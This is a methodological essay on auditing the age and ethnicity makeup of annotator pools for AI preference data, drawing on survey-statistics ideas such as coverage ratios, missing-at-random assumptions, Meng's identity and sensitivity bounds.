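Sparrow's demographic tables report age and ethnicity separately, as most published figures do. Such tables can match the census even when the pool has nobody from a particular combination of age and ethnicity. The invented pool below has 1,000 annotators, and the census columns show how a representative 1,000 adults in England and Wales would be distributed across the same groups.

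| | Census: white | Census: ethnic minority | Census: total | Pool: white | Pool: ethnic minority | Pool: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 620 | 146 | 766 | 605 | 161 | 766 |
| 65 and over | 219 | 15 | 234 | 234 | 0 | 234 |
| Total | 839 | 161 | 1,000 | 839 | 161 | 1,000 |

The pool's age and ethnicity totals all equal the census figures, so separate tables would show coverage ratios of exactly 1 for older people and for minorities, even though the pool has no older minority annotators. The other three combinations have ratios of 0.98, 1.07 and 1.10, which would not look unusual. A random draw of 1,000 people would almost never miss a group that makes up 1.5% of the population, so in a pool this large the absence of older minority annotators would be clear evidence of a problem.

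The missing group, older people from ethnic minorities, is easy to overlook because 93.6% of older people in England and Wales are white, while 3.8% are Asian and 1.4% are Black (ONS, 2023). A recruiter could fill a quota for older people entirely with white annotators and a quota for minorities entirely with younger ones. Yet the group includes about 708,000 people.

The published tables for Sparrow don't show how many annotators were both over 65 and from an ethnic minority. Since 3% of annotators were over 65, this group made up between 0% and 3% of the pool, which gives a coverage ratio between 0 and 2. If the pool had 533 people and the proportion of its older members who were white matched that of older people generally, it would have had one older annotator from an ethnic minority.

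Kirk and colleagues made the joint comparison for PRISM, crossing age, gender and ethnicity in its British and American samples. Prolific had not matched the samples to the census on these combinations. When a place took too long to fill, as could happen with those reserved for people over 65, Prolific gave it to someone from a different group. In the British sample, white people aged 55 to 64 were over-represented and those aged 65 and over were under-represented, but the sample looked fairly balanced if the two age bands were merged. Because merging bands can hide such shortages, an auditor should do it only when the counts are too small to analyze the bands separately.

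When a table combines age, ethnicity and gender, some cells have few or no people. Kirk and colleagues calculated that a sample of 300 should include 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24. Another cell, Asian women aged 45 to 54, was empty. A random sample would miss a group with an expected count of 0.83 about 44% of the time, so the absence of such a group is weak evidence of a recruitment problem.

Testing many cells also produces false alarms. Crossing six age bands with five ethnic groups gives 30 cells, and if the tests were independent, a pool drawn at random from the population would fail at least one test at the 5% level about 79% of the time. The auditor should choose a few combinations in advance, such as people over 65 from ethnic minorities, and treat unexpected results in other cells as reasons to investigate further.

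### Counting people and counting labels

All the ratios so far count each annotator once, although some supply many more labels than others. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, warn that labelling projects often set no limit on how many labels one person may supply. The label-based coverage ratio replaces the group's share of annotators with its share of labels.

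The table uses an invented pool of 100 people with Sparrow's age mix, three of them over 65. It applies Community Alignment's median of 26 conversations per person and its maximum of 249. Anyone the table doesn't mention completes 26 conversations.

| Who completes 249 conversations | Conversations by people over 65 | All conversations | Share by people over 65 | Coverage ratio by labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
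| Nobody | 78 | 2,600 | 3.0% | 0.13 |
| Five younger annotators | 78 | 3,715 | 2.1% | 0.09 |
| One older annotator | 301 | 2,823 | 10.7% | 0.45 |
| All three older annotators | 747 | 3,269 | 22.9% | 0.98 |

The coverage ratio by persons is 0.13 in every row. By labels, it ranges from 0.09 to almost 1, and one older annotator who labels a lot can more than triple it. In the last row, three people supply nearly a quarter of the data. An audit that counted only labels would pass this pool, even though those three people would represent the preferences of about 11 million older adults.

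The label ratio measures how much weight a group carries in training, while the person ratio measures how many different members of the group supply that weight. Each ratio should be reported with the number of people it is based on.

Confidence intervals for label shares must treat the person as the unit. In the row with one busy older annotator, treating all 2,823 conversations as independent would put the older share between 9.5% and 11.8%, but removing that one person would cut it to 2.0%. The bootstrap is a better method. The auditor repeatedly draws 100 annotators at random from the pool, allowing repeats, and recalculates the share from all the labels of each person drawn. The spread of the results shows how much the share depends on a few individuals. With only three older annotators, even the bootstrap is unreliable, so the auditor should also report the effect of removing the busiest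 one.

This affects large pools less. Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators, an average of about 65 each, which is close to the median of 67 reported in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The busiest annotator supplied only about 0.3% of the conversations. In PRISM, every participant was asked for six conversations, which avoided most of the problem.

Labels can also be unevenly spread across topics. Sparrow's annotators could skip sensitive subjects without penalty, so the people who judged replies about sex or suicide may have differed from the whole pool. Fleisig and colleagues add that when few people label each item, an annotator with relevant experience is less likely to see it. If people over 65 supply 3% of the labels and each comparison goes to one person, 97% of the comparisons get no label from anyone in that age group. Sending each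 comparison to ten randomly chosen annotators would reduce that to about 74%.

### How to report the result

A report should name the population, the record and its date, and describe any screening rules. It should give both coverage ratios for each combination of age and ethnicity, and its table should include people whose details are missing. The example below uses an invented pool of 1,000 annotators in England and Wales. Each range runs from the ratio if none of the people with missing details belong to the group to the ratio if all of them do.

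| Group | Annotators | Share of adults | Ratio by persons | Share of labels | Ratio by labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, under 65 | 720 | 62.0% | 1.16 to 1.26 | 76% | 1.23 to 1.32 |
| White, 65 and over | 45 | 21.9% | 0.21 to 0.48 | 3% | 0.14 to 0.41 |
| Ethnic minority, under 65 | 170 | 14.6% | 1.16 to 1.57 | 15% | 1.03 to 1.44 |
| Ethnic minority, 65 and over | Fewer than 10 | 1.5% | 0 to 4.6 | Withheld | Withheld |
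| Age or ethnicity unknown | 60 | – | – | 6% | – |

These ranges cover only missing answers. If the auditor wants to generalise to future recruitment, sampling intervals belong in a separate column, because a larger pool narrows them but doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by people declining to answer.

The table protects individuals as ONS did in its 2021 population charts, by rounding counts to the nearest five and leaving out those below 10. Without rounding, a reader could subtract the other counts from the total to recover an omitted one. The table marks omitted counts "withheld" because a blank or a zero would suggest that the group is absent, when the pool may include several of its members.

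For older minority annotators, missing details add more uncertainty to the ratio than suppression does. The 60 people with missing details make up 6% of the pool, four times the group's share of the population, so the group could be anywhere from completely absent to heavily over-represented. Only better records can narrow that range. If the vendor runs several similar projects, the auditor can combine their pools, counting each person once, until the group is large enough for its figures to be published.

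## Whether under-represented groups prefer different answers

People over 65 made up 3% of Sparrow's annotators and 23.4% of adults in England and Wales. How far this shortage moved the labels depends on how differently older people would have chosen:

shift in the labels = (group's share of the population − its share of the pool) × (group's preference − everyone else's)

If 60% of older people and 50% of younger people prefer a particular answer, the shortage lowers that answer's share of wins by 0.204 × 10 points, or about 2 points. If both groups prefer it equally often, nothing changes. (The formula assumes that the annotators from each group choose as the rest of their group would.)

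The formula also limits how large the effect can be. Even if every older person preferred one answer and every younger person the other, Sparrow's shortage of older annotators could move the result by only 20 percentage points. For older people from ethnic minorities, who are 1.5% of adults, the limit is 1.5 points. These limits apply only to the average label, and a model can match the average closely while serving a small group badly.

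### Age and the HUMAINE rankings

The best evidence on age comes from HUMAINE, a ranking of chatbots by public preference. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. They aimed to fill 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked the better model or declared a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities such as communication style.

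To turn these choices into rankings, the researchers extended the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for ties:

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

Here η is model A's advantage over model B for a particular participant. It is the difference in the models' general appeal, adjusted for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The term ν sets how common ties are. If equally matched models tie 10% of the time, ν is 0.22, and an age group that gives A an advantage of 0.1 will choose A in 49.5% of comparisons and B in 40.5%. The researchers then weighted the groups by their census proportions to produce an overall ranking.

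A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older people and came first among them in both countries.

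Older people declared more ties, 12.5% against 9.7% for the youngest group. Ties rose more clearly with age, from 32% to 39%, when participants judged how well the models had reasoned and done the task. On communication style, every age group declared ties between 17% and 20% of the time.

Ranks can make small differences look large. Many of the lower-placed models were too close to separate statistically, so a slight change in appeal could move one of them several places, and even dividing the participants at random would change some ranks. But chance is unlikely to explain why age mattered more than ethnicity, because the researchers collected similar numbers of comparisons for every group, and Magistral did worse among older participants in both countries.

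A harder problem is that HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics, so some of its age differences may come from what people asked rather than which answers they prefer. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that older people asked about elections and travel more often than younger people. Younger annotators could label older people's prompts if only the questions differ, but the developer needs older annotators if preferences differ.

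Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which sells demographically balanced samples and so has a commercial interest in finding that demographics matter. They ran HUMAINE on Prolific's own panel. Census weighting corrected the size of each age group but could not correct for differences between older Prolific members and older people who would never join a panel. The oldest age band starts at 55, so the results do not isolate the preferences of people over 65, the smallest age group in Sparrow's pool.

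The ranking model adds the effects of age and ethnicity together, so it cannot detect a preference specific to, say, older Black people. As a partial check, Petrova and colleagues compared how often people in each combination of age and ethnicity declared a tie with the rate predicted from the separate effects. The largest difference was 2.0 percentage points in the US and 2.3 in the UK. These differences are small, but tie rates don't measure which models the people in each combination preferred.

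### From a group's choices to a model

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew small groups from their census-matched American and British samples, found the model each group rated highest on average, and calculated how well it suited others. Some groups had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from the whole national sample. Others had 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over.

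Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population poorly. In the American sample, all-male groups also made choices that suited the population less well than those of mixed groups of the same size. The choices of all-white groups gave higher average satisfaction across the whole American sample than the choices of mixed groups, but lower satisfaction among people who were not white.

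Most labelling pools skew young, but in this experiment people aged 45 and over chose the model, and the effect was measured on people under 45. The experiment therefore cannot show how older people fare when younger people choose. No choice would have pleased everyone. In the American sample, people picked the most popular model at most 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others.

Choosing one of 21 finished models is also a cruder use of preferences than training a model on them. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tuned models on different groups' ratings and compared the results. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to prompts about gender. They then tuned seven small and medium-sized models on equal amounts of feedback from white and Black participants, and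 repeated this with participants grouped by gender and by politics.

Models tuned on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models tuned on Black participants' ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those tuned on men's. Another AI model did the scoring, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Ali and colleagues did not compare models by age, because age had affected only the ratings of helpfulness, where people aged 51 to 60 gave lower ratings than those aged 18 to 30.

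So group differences can persist after training, but these experiments compared pools that each came entirely from one group. If the effect grows in proportion to a group's share, adding a missing group that makes up 13% of the population would move the emotional-awareness score by about 0.6 points. The way the researchers combined ratings had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 15.8 for a majority vote.

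### Offensive, impolite and unsafe text

In earlier research, people rated text instead of choosing between answers. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes POPQUORN, a dataset labelled by 1,484 people recruited through Prolific and matched to the US population on sex, age and race. Some rated how offensive Reddit comments were, some rated the politeness of work emails, and others answered questions about a passage by highlighting the relevant words. The table shows the differences between groups after adjusting for gender, education and the text.

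| Task and scale | Aged over 65, compared with 18 to 25 | Black, compared with white | Hispanic, compared with white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Politeness, 1 to 5 | +0.21 | +0.13 | 0.00 |
| Reading accuracy, 0 to 1 | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.09 |

Black annotators found the same comments more offensive than white annotators did, while Hispanic annotators found them less offensive. If an auditor combined both groups into a single "ethnic minority" group, the two differences would largely cancel out.

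The age pattern for offensiveness is irregular. Compared with the youngest group, people aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher, people over 65 gave ratings only 0.12 points higher, and people aged 25 to 29 gave ratings 0.19 points lower. Only 262 people rated the comments, across ten age bands, so a few unusually sensitive people could have produced the peak at 60 to 64. The regression accounted for differences between comments but not for the habits of individual annotators, who rated about 50 comments each, so it makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

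If we take the 0.30-point gap between people over 65 and people aged 25 to 29 at face value, a shortage as severe as Sparrow's would lower an average rating by only about 0.06 points on the five-point scale. That could still change the label for a borderline comment.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked Americans of varied ages and ethnicities to judge the safety of 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. After the researchers removed careless raters, 104 remained. Each judged every conversation, so differences between groups could not come from differences in topic, as they might in HUMAINE.

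Among ethnic groups, Latine raters agreed with one another most on a standard index of reliability, but white raters agreed most on two other measures. Raters in a group may agree with one another and still reach the same average judgement as everyone else, so these results are weaker evidence of different preferences than POPQUORN's. Only 27 raters were from Generation X or older, too few to estimate an age effect precisely.

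The widest gap in DICES was between crowdworkers and experts. Aroyo and colleagues found that the crowdworkers' majority verdict differed from a safety expert's on 34% of conversations. In most of these cases, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. A developer's choice between experts and crowdworkers may therefore affect safety labels more than the crowdworkers' ages do.

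### Evidence that groups differ little

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found almost no difference between age groups. They collected about 23,000 judgements from 550 people on 2,262 everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, the user has five minutes left to book a trip to Iceland in a flash sale but has not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people who judged it preferred to wait.

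The researchers calculated how often each group favoured the action that showed a particular trait. People aged 55 and over favoured the impulsive action 41% of the time, compared with 43% for those aged 18 to 34. For the assertive action, the figures were 48% and 51%. The largest gap between any two age bands on any of the four traits was six points, and men and women were never more than two points apart. The breakdown did not include ethnicity.

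These rates are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so opposite differences could cancel. Suppose older people favour the assertive action 20 percentage points more often than everyone else in quarrels with neighbours and 20 points less often in quarrels at work. If the two kinds of quarrel are equally common, older people's overall rate will match everyone else's. A reward model could still learn both differences, because it is trained on individual comparisons, not group averages. The results of Taubenfeld and colleagues are evidence against a general tendency for older people to want bolder or kinder advice, but older people could still differ greatly from others on particular questions.

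Demographics are also poor predictors of individual labels. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) examined ten datasets of subjective judgements, including toxicity, irony and social acceptability. Annotators' recorded characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in labels, and the 10.6% came from a dataset that recorded attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. In POPQUORN, demographics explained 2.9% of the variation in offensiveness ratings and 1.4% in politeness ratings. The comment being rated explained another 29% of the variation in offensiveness, which left 68% unexplained.

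Some of that remainder is inconsistency rather than stable preference. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, cites a study in which people gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Other parts may reflect personality, experience or moral beliefs, which few datasets record.

*PRISM-X*, the follow-up to PRISM, gives further reason to doubt that differences between people matter much in training. Participants talked to four models without knowing which was which. They preferred a model tuned on everyone's pooled feedback to the generic model it started from, but tuning to each person's own feedback added only a marginal gain. Most of the benefit seems to have come from preferences that people share. However, the pooled feedback came from a diverse group, so the experiment did not test what happens when older people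 or minorities are missing. Each person had also supplied only a handful of conversations, which is little material for learning an individual's tastes.

### How a weak predictor can move the average

Hu and Collier's percentages measure how well an individual's characteristics predict that person's label. A developer training a reward model is more concerned with how far the average label moves when a group is missing. Averaging thousands of labels mostly cancels out differences between individuals, but it does not remove the effect of differences between groups if the pool has the groups in the wrong proportions.

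Suppose annotators choose between a plain answer and a chatty one. The plain answer appeals to 62% of people over 65 and 48% of younger adults. Age is then nearly useless for predicting an individual's choice. The share of variation it explains is:

p(1 − p)d² / m(1 − m)

where p is the older group's share of the population, d is the difference between the groups and m is the overall preference for the plain answer. With p = 0.234, d = 0.14 and m = 0.513, age explains 1.4% of the variation, the same share as demographics explained for politeness in POPQUORN. Yet the shortage changes which answer wins.

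| Pool | Share over 65 | Comparisons the plain answer wins | Tuned model gives the plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches adults in England and Wales | 23.4% | 51.3% | 62% |
| Matches Sparrow | 3% | 48.4% | 35% |

The last column rests on the same assumptions as the coffee and tea example. Under them, a 2.9-point shift in the labels becomes a 27-point shift in the model's behaviour.

The example depends on opinion being almost evenly divided. If 84% of older people and 70% of younger adults preferred the plain answer, the groups would still differ by 14 points, but the plain answer would win easily in both pools and both tuned models would give it almost every time. An auditor should therefore look for close comparisons as well as groups that disagree.

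### Which tasks are most at risk

Group differences should be smallest where an answer is either right or wrong, because age groups cannot differ much in wanting accurate answers if nearly everyone wants them. Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM's participants what mattered in a model. The participants agreed strongly on factuality, fluency and helpfulness, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, where scores averaged 54 and varied widely.

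Groups can still differ in how well they recognise correct answers. On POPQUORN's reading questions, people over 65 did as well as the youngest annotators, but people aged 50 to 54 scored 0.12 higher. Scores also differed between ethnic groups, which Pei and Jurgens link to unequal education and economic opportunity. Part of the variation in scores came from annotators who found the right passage but highlighted too much of it. These differences are errors, not preferences, and a developer can reduce them more directly by improving the instructions or checking answers against a source than by matching the pool to a census.

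In HUMAINE, age groups ranked the models differently even though 71.5% of conversations were requests for information. Correct answers can still differ in style. Two accurate explanations of a medical test, for example, can differ in length, warmth and technical vocabulary, and older and younger readers might reasonably disagree about which is better.

Judgments of offensiveness and emotional tone differ more clearly by ethnicity, at least in American data. HUMAINE adds little on safety because participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time. Ordinary conversations seldom test those qualities. For less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings, *Beyond Consensus* reports that demographics do not consistently explain disagreement. The research it reviews on sentiment is mixed.

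Labels on political subjects such as abortion or immigration could differ between groups far more than labels on the politeness of an email. When Hu and Collier applied a similar analysis to Americans' votes in the 2012 presidential election, recorded characteristics explained 72% of the variation. Those characteristics included political attitudes, so age and ethnicity alone would have explained less.

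Since the differences depend so much on the task, a developer would do better to measure them on its own prompts than to borrow a figure from HUMAINE or POPQUORN. It could ask equal numbers of older and younger people to judge the same pairs of answers, so that differences in topic aren't mistaken for differences in preference. For a single pair, it would need about 200 people from each age group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the plain-answer example, 62% against 48%. Most panels could supply 200 younger people, but a pool like Sparrow's, with 3% of its members over 65, would need nearly 7,000 annotators to include 200 people over that age.

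## What the missing-at-random assumption says

A comparison between older and younger annotators applies to older people in general only if the older people in the pool choose the way other older people would. Anyone who weights labels by age assumes this.

### Three ways to be missing

The statisticians Donald Rubin and Roderick Little developed the usual vocabulary, and Rubin set out the main distinction in 1976. For each adult in the target population, let R be 1 if the person is in the pool and 0 if not. Let X be the characteristics recorded in both the pool's data and the population record, here age and ethnicity. Let Y be 1 if the person prefers answer A to answer B and 0 otherwise. The auditor can learn X for the whole population but Y only for people in the pool.

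People are missing completely at random if everyone has the same chance of being in the pool:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1)

A lottery among all adults would achieve this if nobody refused to take part. Apart from chance differences, the pool would then match the population on age, ethnicity and preference.

People are missing at random if their chance of being in the pool varies with the recorded characteristics but not, among people alike on those characteristics, with preference:

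P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)

Sarig and colleagues write the same condition as Y ⊥ R | X, meaning that Y and R are independent once X is known. Under this condition, older annotators prefer A as often as older people outside the pool do, which is why weighting works.

People are missing not at random if the chance of being in the pool still varies with Y among people with the same X. This can happen even if nobody joins because of their preference. For example, if older people who are comfortable with computers are more likely both to join a platform and to enjoy chatty answers, older annotators will on average like chatty answers more than other older people do.

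A coverage table can show that people are not missing from an annotator pool completely at random, as Sparrow's ratio of 0.13 for people over 65 did. But it cannot show whether they are missing at random or missing not at random. Either is compatible with any coverage ratio, because the difference depends on the unrecorded preferences of people outside the pool.

Whether the assumption holds also depends on what X contains. If comfort with computers were the only thing linking membership to preference, and both the vendor and the census recorded it, adding it to X would make the assumption true. Weighting also requires positivity, which means that everyone has some chance of joining given their X. Suppose a platform excludes people without a computer. If X included computer ownership, the auditor would see that this group has no annotators. With only age and ethnicity in X, the auditor would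 not see this and would weight older computer owners to represent all older people.

### How the phone-location audit's assumption differs

The "no selection bias" condition of Coston and colleagues is similar, since it fails if SafeGraph captures voters better or worse than non-voters of the same age or race.

The two audits use coverage differently, however. In North Carolina, the researchers wanted to measure coverage itself, but could do so only for people who voted. If the missing-at-random assumption failed there, the estimated coverage gap would be wrong for the wider population. In a labelling pool, the outcome is people's preferences, which the developer can measure only for those the pool covers. An auditor could therefore calculate every coverage ratio correctly without learning anything about the opinions of the people left out.

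The North Carolina condition is also easier to check, because another dataset with known visitors could help test it. But no dataset records which of two chatbot answers a person missing from the annotator pool would prefer until someone asks that person.

### One coverage table, two true answers

Suppose a quarter of adults are 65 or over. Answer A is preferred by 60% of younger adults and 40% of older ones, so its true support is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Only 3% of annotators are 65 or over, and the younger annotators choose as younger adults in general would. The first two columns of figures below differ only in how the older annotators choose. In the last column, the preferences of older people in general are different.

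| | Older annotators are typical | Older annotators are unusual | Older people like A more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older annotators who prefer A | 40% | 58% | 58% |
| All older people who prefer A | 40% | 40% | 58% |
| Coverage ratio, 65 and over | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Support for A in the pool | 59.4% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| Support for A after weighting | 55.0% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| True support for A | 55.0% | 55.0% | 59.5% |

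Weighting removes the whole error if the older annotators are typical of older people, but only 0.4 points of a 4.9-point error if they are unusual, even though the weighted pool matches the census exactly on age. The coverage ratios are the same in both cases, so no comparison of demographics can distinguish them.

The labels can't show whether the assumption holds either. The pools in the last two columns have the same ages and the same choices, but the weighted figure is 4.5 points too high in one and correct in the other.

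An ordinary pool can produce this error. If 40% of older people prefer A but 58% of older annotators do, an older person who prefers A must be about twice as likely to join the pool as one who prefers B. A pool of 1,000 would have 30 older annotators, and about 17 of them would choose A, instead of the 12 expected if they matched older people in general.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for the error that such selection causes. Let N be the number of people in the population, n the number in the pool and f = n/N the share of the population that the pool includes. Since R is 1 for annotators and 0 for everyone else, averaging R over the whole population gives f, and averaging R × Y and dividing by f gives the pool's support for A. The error is therefore:

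pool average − population average = mean(RY) / f − mean(Y) = (mean(RY) − f × mean(Y)) / f

The part in brackets is the covariance of R and Y. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of Y gives:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

This identity is algebraic, so it holds however the developer recruited the pool, provided the labels record what annotators actually prefer. The correlation measures how strongly pool membership is associated with preference. The middle term depends on how much of the population is missing, and σ is largest when opinion is evenly divided.

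If 1,000 annotators represent 260 million American adults who are split evenly between A and B, σ is 0.5 and the middle term is about 510. A correlation of 0.0001 between membership and preference then gives an error of 0.0001 × 510 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points.

The correlation cannot get very large in this setting because R is 0 for nearly everybody. If all 1,000 annotators preferred A, it would still be only 0.002. Even a correlation of 0.0001 means that people who prefer A are about 11% more likely to be in the pool than people who prefer B.

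More annotators would not help if the developer recruited them in the same way. With 10,000 annotators, people who prefer A would still be 11% more likely to join, the correlation would rise to about 0.0003, and the error would remain 2.5 points. But the usual 95% margin of error would shrink from 3.1 points to 1.0, so the developer would become more confident in a wrong figure. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

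Weighting can reduce the correlation, and Meng gives a version of the formula for weighted averages. But R is 1 for every annotator, so nobody can calculate the correlation from the labels without first getting the true answer from an outside source.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) provided such a source for COVID-19 vaccination by counting the doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared the CDC's counts with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

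| Survey | Typical responses | Characteristics used in weighting | Overestimate, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | Age, gender, race, education, region, income and others | 4 points |

By April, the Delphi–Facebook estimate was no more accurate than you would expect from a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people. This was partly because people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, were under-represented by nearly 20 percentage points even after weighting.

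Household Pulse is the more worrying case for an auditor because its weighted sample closely matched the population on education and race, yet it still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Weighting raised the share of respondents with no education beyond high school from 14% to 39%, the same as among all adults, and lowered the white share from 75% to 62%, close to the true 60%. Within the groups that the survey weighted, vaccinated people must have been more likely to respond, unless the CDC's count or people's answers were badly wrong. Bradley and colleagues allowed for a 5% error in the CDC's count, which still left an overestimate of 11 to 17 points. They suspect that the surveys reached too few rural residents and had the wrong political mix, but neither large survey included a question about politics.

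The errors had been only a few points in January, and Bradley and colleagues point out that they could have grown without any change in who responded. Early in the year, eligibility decided who got a vaccine. Later, personal choice mattered more, and the people who chose vaccination may also have been the people who answer surveys. A fixed group of annotators could likewise be typical of their age group on one kind of prompt and unusual on another.

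Size did not cause the bias, and a small survey is not automatically better. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the CDC's figure. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 points and one with 2,700 by 14 points. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official rates for people aged 18 to 59. It found 24 significant overestimates and five significant underestimates, so an auditor can't assume that the error is always in the same direction.

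*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that Meng's correlation does not account for errors other than sampling bias. Bradley and colleagues accept that their calculation also includes the effects of faults such as misleading question wording. For preference labels, a correlation calculated this way would include the effects of careless clicks and confusing instructions. The objection doesn't change the size of the error, but it means that sampling bias may not explain all of it.

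### Worst-case bounds

Without the missing-at-random assumption, the auditor can still calculate the range of true answers that the data allow. That range is useless if nothing is known about the people outside the pool, because a pool of 1,000 contains about 0.0004% of American adults, so true support for A could be anywhere from almost 0% to almost 100%. Election polls have the same problem. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, notes that when Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski allowed for any possible views among people who did not respond to a poll, its error rose from a reported figure of about 3% to about 49%.

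Partial assumptions narrow the range. The table shows the results for the pool in which 58% of older annotators prefer A, with younger annotators still assumed to be typical of younger people.

| Assumption about older people outside the pool | Their support for A | Overall support for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 45% to 70% |
| Within 20 points of older annotators | 38% to 78% | 54.5% to 64.5% |
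| Same as older annotators (missing at random) | 58% | 59.5% |

The auditor can also work out what would change the winner. A loses its majority only if fewer than 20% of older people prefer it, which is 38 points below the figure for older annotators. A developer may find a gap that large implausible and accept that most people prefer A, without knowing whether the true figure is 55% or 59.5%.

This reassurance depends heavily on the younger annotators, who represent three-quarters of adults. If they are unusual too, an overall error of 9.5 points is enough to remove A's majority, and both large vaccine surveys had bigger errors.

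These bounds use a pattern-mixture model, which starts from how people outside the pool might differ from people in it. A selection model starts from how preference changes the chance of joining. *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* explains both and warns that selection models make untestable assumptions that can strongly affect the results. An auditor can use whichever model is easier to judge. In the worked example, "older annotators are 18 points too favourable to A" and "older people who like A are twice as likely to join" describe the same bias.

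### A sensitivity index

Choosing a limit such as 20 points is somewhat arbitrary. Little, Rebecca Andridge and colleagues developed a more systematic method, the proxy pattern-mixture model, which uses the recorded characteristics to suggest the direction and possible size of the bias. The auditor fits a model that predicts annotators' preferences from those characteristics, then uses the predictions as a proxy for preference and compares their average in the pool with their average in the population. *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model* applies the method to clinical trials and requires only population averages for the people who did not take part, so a census table can be enough.

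The index for percentages, described in *Indices of non-ignorable selection bias for proportions estimated from non-probability samples*, depends on a number between 0 and 1, usually written φ. At 0, membership depends on the proxy and not on preference itself, so people are missing at random. At 1, it depends on preference alone. No data can reveal φ, so the auditor tries several values. Each value sets a multiplier:

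g = (φ + (1 − φ)r) / (φr + 1 − φ)

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and preference in the pool. The multiplier converts a gap in the proxy into a gap in preference, both measured in standard deviations. It equals r when φ is 0, 1 when φ is 0.5, and 1/r when φ is 1. When the proxy is weak, r is small, so the result depends heavily on φ.

For a choice between two answers, the method assumes that each person has an underlying leaning towards A, which follows a normal distribution among annotators. The estimated support for A outside the pool is:

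Φ((u − g × d) / √(1 + g²(v − 1)))

Φ converts a score on the normal curve into a percentage, and u is the score that corresponds to the pool's support for A. d is the gap between the pool's average proxy and the population's, in standard deviations, and v is the proxy's variance in the population divided by its variance in the pool. In the worked example, age is the only characteristic, d is 1.29 and v is 6.44. Treating a two-way age split this way is a rough approximation, but it shows how the index behaves.

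| φ | Estimate if 40% of older annotators prefer A | Estimate if 58% of older annotators prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 59.5% |
| 0.1 | 49% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 34% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |

The estimates vary so widely because age barely predicts preference in this pool. The correlation r is about 0.09 when 40% of older annotators prefer A and about 0.009 when 58% do. With the unusual older annotators, a φ of about 0.08 would give the true answer of 55%, but the auditor cannot know this.

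The direction of the estimates is fragile too. They fall as φ rises because the pool has too few older people and its older annotators are slightly less likely to choose A than its younger ones. In a pool of 1,000, about 17 of the 30 older annotators choose A, while 18 would match the younger group's rate. If 19 chose A, the estimates would rise with φ instead. If 80% of older people outside the pool preferred A, true support would be 65%, higher than every estimate in the table.

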